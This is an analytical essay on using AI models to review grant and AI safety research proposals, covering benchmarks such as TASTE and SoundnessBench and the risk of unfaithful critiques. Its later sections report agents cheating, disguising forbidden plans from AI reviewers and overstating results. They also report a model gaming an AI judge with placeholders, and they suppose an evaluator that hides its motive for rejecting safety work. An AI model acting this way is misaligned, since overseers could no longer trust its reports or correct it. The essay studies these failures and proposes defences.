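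In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Geraint Rees of University College London warns that if AI agents both write and review proposals, the system would end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". Applicants can run a proposal through a model many times and keep the version that scores best. The proposal's score would then rise even if the research plan stayed the same, and the final critique might include praise for rigour that exists mostly in the wording.

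Rees and RoRI's director, James Wilsdon, want funders to pay more attention to applicants' records and less to polished proposals. They suggest in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that AI could shortlist candidates whose records are consistent with the claims in their applications. People could check the reasons given by a tool used this way, such as a missing dataset or a paper that doesn't exist. Trattner and LaRosa object that records also reflect who received money earlier. A researcher studying news in a little-spoken language may have no dataset because nobody has funded one.

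### UKRI's retrospective trial

UKRI itself is moving more slowly than CRANE did. In September 2026, the month of the CRANE reports, it announced eight changes to grant assessment, due to begin in October. UKRI says they include a test of initial triage by its own staff, who could reject proposals without sending them to reviewers, and a retrospective trial comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions UKRI made. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031 while keeping human judgment central to funding decisions.

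A retrospective trial is much safer than a live one because no applicant can lose a grant. However, the rate at which the tool agrees with past decisions can be misleading. If UKRI had funded 20% of the applications in a sample, a tool that rejected everything would agree with 80% of UKRI's decisions. The trial should therefore report how many funded proposals the tool would have rejected at each possible cut-off.

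UKRI publishes the titles and abstracts of projects it funds, but not those of unsuccessful applications. A model trained after these decisions may also score a funded project higher because its abstract was in the training data, while the critique praises the project's aims and methods. The tool would then look more accurate on past applications than it would be on new ones. Testing the tool on applications whose outcomes became public after the model was trained would avoid most of this problem.

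UKRI could test the critiques in the same trial at little extra cost. It could score each proposal several times and keep every critique, then plant known faults in a sample of proposals and check whether the critiques and scores change together. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* project, led by Thelwall, already includes plans to simulate the use of AI scores in grant reviewing and study the effects on equality. Francesco Osborne, who works with Knoth, wants AI to be a supportive and explainable tool that leaves people in charge. To be explainable to a rejected applicant, the tool would have to identify faults that would raise the proposal's score if fixed.

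## AI models as judges of AI safety research proposals

A grant funder can check an AI reviewer against thousands of past decisions. AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce risks from AI systems, has a much shorter record, and a project's value may depend on how future systems behave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. The best of 19 models agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

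### Building the 92 pairs

TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals, each with one marked as better. Baig and colleagues made them in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from real projects pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.
2. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience acted as raters. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5, and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
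3. The four raters split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. The study kept two proposals as a pair if one rater felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

The strict filter was necessary because the raters barely agreed. A rater's preference between two proposals matched those of the raters in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that raters held with strong confidence after a discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

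A model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17%, one rater had misread the proposal. In 23%, the raters had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

The correct answers also come from very few people. Two of the ten raters supplied 65 of the 92, and four raters supplied none.

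### What the human figure measures

Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%, though no one took the test itself. For each proposal, the researchers drew a score from a rater who had not discussed the proposal with the person who set the answer. They then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal in each pair was the one marked as better. Excluding ties, the two matched 77% of the time across 85 pairs. For the 50 pairs in which another rater had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

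The 77% may be slightly too low, because many of the comparisons are between scores from two people who use the scale differently. It may also be too high, because the researchers tested the effects of their filters on the same ratings they used to calculate it. When they varied which pairs the ten-appearance cap removed, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

Most of the other raters agreed with the marked answer on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. A model that always sided with the majority of the other raters would score about 80%, so a perfect score would not mean perfect agreement with experts.

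### How the models did

Each model judged every pair with the research questions shown and hidden, and with the proposals in both orders. The second column below combines all of these judgments. The other columns separate the 74 pairs in which the proposals were written for different questions from the 18 in which they were written for the same one.

| Model | All pairs | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
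|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 51% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 43% | 22% | 56% |

With so few pairs, these percentages are rough. The 95% interval for Fable 5 is:

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 60% ± 10%

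Fable 5 got 55 of the 92 pairs right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would get at least 55 right about half the time.

The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats the pairs as independent, and they aren't. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model's opinion of those four affects 40 of its answers. Haiku 4.5 got roughly three quarters of those 40 right, but its accuracy fell to 40% on the other 52 pairs. Fable 5 did better on the 52 pairs, with 62%, compared with about 70% for the human raters.

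Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

Newer models did not do better. The nine models in the study released after Fable 5 had accuracies from 46% (GLM 5.2) to 59% (Kimi K3). Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so none of the nine clearly beat chance.

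The prompt affected accuracy about as much as the choice of model. The main prompt asked models to predict how one particular rater had scored the proposals. Asking for the model's own judgement instead raised Opus 5 from 51% to 62% but lowered Sonnet 5 from 52% to 46%. Fable 5 scored only 46% without the instructions the human raters had received. Adding examples of past ratings to those instructions brought Kimi K3 to 66% but cut Opus 5 to 41%.

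The researchers left the examples out of the main test because models used them to find shortcuts. One model described a rater as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the kinds of project that rater liked. That might help a model predict the rater's scores, but it does little to help it judge whether a proposal is good.

### Verdicts without a test of the reasons

The models gave their reasons in a paragraph of 80 to 120 words, which the prompt required before they stated the probability that the first proposal had scored higher. The paragraph could therefore have influenced that probability, unless the model had already decided in its reasoning before writing the paragraph.

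The human raters could also comment on each proposal, but Baig and colleagues don't report comparing those comments with the models' reasons. They also didn't edit the reasons to see whether the verdicts changed. TASTE measures verdicts but doesn't test whether the critiques faithfully reflect how the models reached them.

One of its experiments comes close to such a test. The raters were told to judge the ideas and not how well they answered the question, and the models saw the same instructions. Yet when both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 classified 42% of the models' justifications as resting mainly on which proposal answered it better, compared with 5% when the proposals were written for different questions.

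When the researchers then hid the question, accuracy on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models, while average accuracy on the other pairs didn't change. The justifications had pointed to something that affected the verdicts, as a faithful explanation should.

This result is only about averages. A stricter test would compare how often verdicts flipped when the justification had cited the question and when it hadn't. With 18 pairs, a gain of 17 points is about three pairs per model. The gain also took the five models only from 29% to 47%, so without the question they still did no better than guessing.

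Another analysis suggests that models can identify qualities the experts value but give them little weight. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, tractable and novel. They then correlated each model's ratings with its own verdicts and with the human verdicts.

| Quality, as the model rated it | Correlation with the model's verdicts | Correlation with the human verdicts |
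|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their judgments of importance had little relation to the experts' choices. Their novelty ratings matched the experts' choices much better, yet had almost no relation to the models' own choices. If the ratings follow bell curves, picking the proposal a model rates as more novel would agree with the experts about 65% to 72% of the time, more often than any of the five models did in the main test. This pattern comes from the same 92 pairs, so it may not hold for new ones.

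This resembles a reviewer raising a concern about a paper and then ignoring it in the score. But the models rated novelty in separate prompts, so the ratings don't show that the models considered novelty when comparing the proposals.

The order of the proposals also affected some verdicts. Swapping the proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Running the same prompt again changed it by 16 points, so a large part of the 25-point change was noise, but some was due to position. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points.

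### Would more time help?

Some readers of the study objected that neither the raters nor the models had a fair chance. The raters had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Search might well matter, since 9% of the raters' disagreements arose because one rater didn't know about relevant earlier work.

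A related complaint is that the human raters discussed their scores with a colleague, while the models worked alone. Human agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion. The authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They defended the design by arguing that a capable reasoning model should make better use of a larger thinking budget than of a prompt telling it to imitate a debate. They also expected that some more elaborate setup would raise the scores.

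That defence works for Fable 5, which improved with more reasoning, but not for most of the other models, which didn't. Nobody seems to have published a version in which models search the literature or debate each other, or in which experts spend a day on each proposal. The 17-point gap is therefore between quick judgements by models and quick judgements by experts.

### A larger test with machine learning proposals

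TASTE is small, so its findings would be more convincing if a larger benchmark showed similar weaknesses. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 machine learning proposals. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the proposals by extracting the hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, from papers submitted to ICLR from 2022 to 2026. The 12 models had to decide whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

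The labels come from the soundness ratings that ICLR reviewers gave the full papers. The researchers labeled a proposal sound if its paper averaged 3 or more out of 4 (641 proposals) and unsound if it averaged 2 or less (458). They dropped papers with averages in between and papers on which the reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence.

The study used two prompts: a standard one for a structured assessment, and a strict one with instructions to choose a low soundness rating unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

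| Model | Unsound proposals approved, standard | Unsound proposals approved, strict | Sound proposals approved, standard | Sound proposals approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 27.8% | 97.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 10.9% | 96.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 60.7% | 99.4% | 76.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 19.9% | 91.8% | 36.2% |

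With the standard prompt, the average model approved almost three quarters of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt fixed that by rejecting most of the sound ones as well. A simple way to combine both kinds of error is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of sound proposals approved + share of unsound proposals rejected) / 2

A model that ignores the proposals would score 50%. The models averaged 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, so the strict prompt mainly moved the threshold and left them about as bad at telling the two groups apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and improved from 63% to 69%.

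Every model had to write a detailed justification before giving its label. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced accuracy with the standard prompt, at 70%, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals, including many that had passed with a milder prompt. Its justifications for these rejections may have identified real flaws, but they can't explain why it rejected one proposal rather than another, because it rejected them all.

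The labels are based on ratings from ICLR reviewers, who saw the results and so may have marked a paper down for problems that nobody could have spotted in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. By these labels, models using the standard prompt still approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals on average. The models' optimism is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the ICLR ratings, though only one expert labelled each proposal. The models tested are also older than the best ones in TASTE.

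### Agreement with experts as a standard

Both benchmarks treat expert opinion as the right answer. This is fairly reasonable for soundness, since a missing control is a flaw whatever the experiment finds. The value of a safety project is harder to judge in advance. Nobody had carried out the proposals in TASTE, and even a finished project's value may not be clear until more capable systems exist.

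Experts can also agree because they share assumptions. All ten raters came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, so they may have similar views on which problems matter. TASTE would mark a model wrong for disagreeing with them even if the model was right. The filter for strong confidence also favours clear-cut cases, while some of the most valuable projects may be ones that experts disagree about.

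Baig and colleagues defend the standard because a model that predicts experienced researchers' judgements could stand in for their feedback, even if those judgements are fallible. Some of the failures they found are also mistakes whether or not the experts are right, such as a model changing its verdict when two proposals swap places or judging by a criterion its instructions told it to set aside.

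Other benchmarks don't use expert opinions. *TastyBench* ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gained citations, then checks whether a model's ranking matches. Citations are easy to count, but they partly reflect how fashionable a topic is.

Experimental results are a more reliable standard. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So a model can outdo experts at choosing experiments when its choices can be checked against results. But the problems were fixed in advance, so this doesn't test whether a model can tell which problem is worth working on.

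Anthropic relies on the same kind of standard for its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that try to fix known faults in other models, because a benchmark can be used to test whether each fix works. No such benchmark exists for choosing between two untried safety proposals, and a persuasive critique may be most of what a human overseer has to judge them by.

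## What unfaithful critiques would mean for evaluating alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI agents now produce some of it faster than people can read it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that human researchers limit progress because they have far more promising ideas than time. Their agents studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

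Some of this work is partly meant for AI readers. Language models conduct and write all the studies in *Mirror*, an automated journal about the inner workings of AI models. According to The Living Library, the studies are also meant to become training data for future automated safety research systems.

A laboratory that can't read everything its AI agents produce still has to decide which proposals get computing time and which results to trust. An AI reviewer could make a first pass at these decisions in minutes.

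### Research with a score and research without one

Agents can already do alignment research without anyone judging their ideas, provided a benchmark measures success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

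share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 53%.

The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

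The agents produced 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues call "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". An unfaithful critique of one of these methods would do limited harm, because the benchmarks test the method directly. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why much alignment research is of that kind. Developers can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the dangerous model. Experts often disagree about such questions, and their judgement may be wrong in consistent ways. Deciding which research directions deserve resources requires similar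 judgement. When TASTE tested a version of this task, the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time.

Some unmeasured work is easier to evaluate than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He suggests doing a great deal of this research first, then using the results to help automate conceptual research safely.

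### What reading the reasons can check

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI evaluator for research that has no benchmark. The argument that unfaithful critiques weaken oversight then has four steps:

1. The laboratory has more proposals than its researchers can assess, so the evaluator approves some and rejects the rest.
2. Nobody can compare these verdicts with the right answers, because the value of the research may not be clear for years.
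3. The researchers instead read a sample of critiques. If the reasons are sound, they trust the verdicts, including verdicts on proposals they haven't read.
4. This trust is justified only if the stated reasons account for the verdicts. If something else produced them, checking the reasons doesn't check the verdicts.

The second step fails for work like that of Chen and colleagues, where benchmarks test the methods. The third step would matter less if people read the proposals themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing their work directly, though a model's help is useful when the records are long. That is a good reason to read proposals where possible, but there aren't enough readers for all of them.

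A critique written after the verdict can still meet the condition in the fourth step, as long as it accurately reports what mattered.

### An invented example

An AI evaluator that ignores the concerns in its own critiques weakens oversight in a different way from one that bases its scores on unstated reasons. If 100 proposals each have a fatal flaw, and the evaluator names the flaw in 80 critiques but rejects only 40 of the proposals, it has accepted at least 40 proposals despite identifying their fatal flaws.

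| Critique | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | 40 | 40 |
| Doesn't name it | 0 | 20 |

A person who reads all the critiques and recognises every flaw named in them can reject the other 40 proposals. That leaves 20 flawed proposals that neither the evaluator nor that person has caught.

In practice, the flawed proposals would be mixed with good ones. Suppose the batch also has 900 sound proposals, and the evaluator approves them all but wrongly alleges a fatal flaw in 90. The person would then have 130 approved proposals with an alleged fatal flaw to check, and 40 of the allegations would be right. If they instead checked 130 approved proposals chosen at random and caught every flaw, they would find only about eight bad ones. The critiques are valuable here even though the evaluator approved half of the proposals it had correctly warned about.

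A second evaluator might also reject 40 of the 100 flawed proposals, but because those 40 are written cautiously. It approves the other 60, which are written confidently, and its critiques praise their rigour without mentioning the flaws. Reading these critiques would not help anyone find the flaws, and someone who trusts them would approve all 60 proposals.

The first evaluator needs a rule that sends serious concerns to a person. The second needs a cue test that varies the proposals' tone. The second evaluator would still miss the flaws even if tone no longer influenced it, so the laboratory would also need a better evaluator or people to read the proposals.

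An evaluator can approve a flawed proposal because of its confident tone and write a critique that doesn't mention the tone's influence. A reader can still catch the mistake from the critique, but only if the critique names the flaw.

### Further risks, observed and conjectured

A model has already learned to exploit an AI judge's scores. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. A judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper and rewarded a match. The model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ...", and the judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, then rewarded the match. The judge's reasoning did produce its verdict, but it was evaluating an idea the model had never proposed.

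*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes systems that use AI reviews as a reward signal for improving papers. If a lab trained its alignment agents this way, it would reward whatever drives the evaluator's scores, including reasons missing from the written critiques. This remains a conjecture, but it would be dangerous because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

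Such training might also change which questions agents study. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns that research optimised for automated evaluation may become defensive, answering familiar objections and avoiding questions whose importance is hard to show in advance.

Agents have also tried to mislead the models that check them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from an AI reviewer. None of the eight produced a method that ranked in the top three for its fault. The monitor that caught the cheating could read the agents' reasoning, but an evaluator that reads only a proposal can't.

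Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also offers first-hand but unmeasured evidence from harder tasks. It reports that quality as assessed by an AI reviewer can be "surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress". Runs that cheat and overstate their results may accomplish less but look better, and AI reviewers sometimes believed such accounts even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. These observations mostly concern Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the piece gave about a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year.

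AI reviewers also raise the same points as each other more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. The AI reviewers used three models from different companies, so evaluators from one model family may overlap more. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores.

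Agreement isn't the same as shared error, since two good evaluators should often agree. It is still a conjecture that AI evaluators would miss the same flaws in alignment research, but it would matter a great deal. If each of two evaluators misses a flaw with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two evaluators each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the second evaluator adds much less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

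The evidence that AI evaluators favour AI-written work is mixed. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. But the rewriting model had seen an AI review of the original, so the higher scores might reflect a preference for machine-written prose, better answers to the reviewer's complaints, or both. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI evaluators would favour AI-written alignment proposals.

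The most serious conjecture is that a misaligned evaluator could deliberately hide its reasons. For example, it might reject work on detecting models like itself but criticise the sample size in its review. If it chose only real weaknesses, a person checking the critiques would find nothing false. Reading the evaluator's visible reasoning might not reveal the real motive either, because models can increasingly leave specified content out of that reasoning. None of this shows that current evaluators hide their reasons, and the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe don't require deliberate sabotage.

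### The case for using critiques anyway

A criticism that people can check is useful whatever caused it. If an AI evaluator says an experiment lacks a control group, a researcher can check whether it has one and ignore the score. On this view, asking whether the missing control group caused a score of 3 is a distraction.

There is good evidence that AI critiques can supply good criticisms, though not a complete list of them. Kim and colleagues found that about 26% of the problems AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. The AAAI conference supplied AI critiques without scores, and Biswas and colleagues report that 46.6% of the committee members who answered its survey thought the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. But 49.4% thought it missed points a human would probably have caught.

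The approach is weaker when the criticism is hard to check. People can confirm "there is no control group" in a minute, but they might need a research project to check "a more capable model would recognise this test and behave well during it". Suppose people in the invented example judge 70% of the alleged fatal flaws correctly. Of the 130 approved proposals with an alleged fatal flaw, they would correctly reject 28 of the 40 flawed ones and wrongly reject 27 of the 90 sound ones.

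Checking critiques also takes time. The AI reviewers studied by Kim and colleagues raised an average of 4.2 criticisms per paper, and the scientists needed nearly ten minutes to rate each criticism. At that rate, checking a similar review of each of the 1,601 methods would take about 1,070 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work. Discarding the scores works if a laboratory can spare that time. Otherwise, it still needs a way to choose which critiques people read.

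A second reply is that human reviewers don't have to pass a faithfulness test. They too have unstated preferences and write their reasons after deciding, yet universities and funders rely on them. Demanding more from AI reviewers could therefore mean rejecting a useful evaluator in favour of a worse one.

Faithfulness need not be an absolute requirement. If an AI evaluator demonstrably made better decisions than people, a laboratory could reasonably use it even if it explained them poorly. For research with no known right answers, though, the laboratory may not have evidence that the AI's decisions are better. Testing an evaluator on two versions of a proposal is also much easier with an AI than with a person, and it matters more because one AI's hidden preference may affect every proposal in the laboratory.

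Another protection in science is that later work normally exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a laboratory might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The same problem applies to human evaluators, so it is a reason to test human and AI evaluators more carefully, not simply to prefer people.

The third reply is that even noisy scores can sort a long list. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated reviewer predicted acceptance about as well as, or better than, one human committee predicted another's decisions. The comparison is indirect because the AI was tested on ICLR papers and the human committees on NeurIPS papers. Baumann and colleagues compared pairs of accepted and rejected ICLR papers. The accepted paper had the higher average AI score in about 71% of pairs,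 compared with 82% for human scores, counting ties as half. Both kinds of score had helped determine the decisions, so neither figure is a clean test of prediction.

A small advantage over chance can be worth having if nobody could read the whole list anyway. But it may not identify outstanding proposals. If scores and quality follow bell curves, then, measured in standard deviations from the average:

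expected quality = correlation × score

If AI scores have a correlation of 0.15 with quality, a proposal that scores two standard deviations above average would have an expected quality only 0.3 standard deviations above average. The 0.15 comes from comparing AI scores with noisy human ratings of ordinary machine learning papers, so the true correlation with quality could be higher. TASTE gives little evidence that current models can sort safety proposals much better than chance.

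*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike, suggests that agents could partly compensate for poor judgement about what to try by testing many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. Leike also notes that researchers currently spend very little time on such judgement. Filtering and repeating works well for experiments that fail because of chance or a coding mistake.

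Repeating an experiment won't expose a false assumption that every version of it shares. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading, and repeating the experiments would produce the same results. A reader of Leike's essay makes a similar point about research by closely related models, which may repeat one another's mistakes with nobody independent to correct them.

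### Designs that would help

A laboratory could run cue tests before using an evaluator. For alignment proposals, useful cues would include a confident tone, the name of the model that wrote the proposal, and whether the work would restrict models like the evaluator. Changing the last of these without changing the proposal's merit would be difficult. If n matched pairs produce no changed verdicts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is roughly:

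3 / n

If no verdict changed in 300 pairs, the true rate of change would probably be below about 1%. In practice, some verdicts will change by chance, so researchers would also need to rerun reviews with nothing altered for comparison. The tests also cover only the influences that researchers thought to include.

Another option is to compute the verdict from the listed concerns. In the invented batch, a rule that rejects any proposal with an alleged fatal flaw would catch 80 of the 100 flawed proposals, up from 40. It would also reject the 90 sound proposals that the evaluator had wrongly criticised. An unstated preference could still affect the verdict by changing which concerns the evaluator lists or how severe it rates them.

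Salimi and colleagues tested a looser version, in which two models analysed an idea and a third read their discussion and gave the verdict. On 177 examples labelled by experts, precision (the share of rewarded ideas that deserved a reward) rose from 85% with a single judge to 100% with this design. The researchers had used the same examples to compare many designs, so the 100% may not hold on other data. Their judges also had a real abstract to compare with each idea, which evaluators of untried safety research would not have.

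Agents may learn to exploit a checklist too. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model trained on checklist scores increasingly claimed to meet the criteria even when the required explanation was missing, and the judge could reward these claims. Scores fell when the researchers regraded suspicious answers with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. This suggests that a checklist should require evidence for each item.

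If a person decides every serious concern, the 90 sound proposals aren't rejected automatically, but false alarms can create a lot of work, as they did for integrity flags. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for alignment research, intends to start with problems that an editor can check efficiently. Its AI system would at first only inform the editor. If it proved accurate, it could return a paper to its authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems. The journal also expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. There are no results from these plans yet.

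A laboratory could also record reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method and motivation before training, then locked the description so the agent couldn't rewrite it to suit the results. A separate monitor rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description. A laboratory could similarly lock an evaluator's critique before the evaluator gives a verdict, but there is no code to compare with the evaluator's reasons, so cue tests would still be necessary.

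Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test research judgement when the right answers are known. One is to use completed projects whose results appeared after a model's training. Another is to have one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team try to find them with AI help. Researchers could extend that exercise by recording whether the evaluator named each hidden error, whether its verdict changed, and whether a person reading only the critique would have caught the error.
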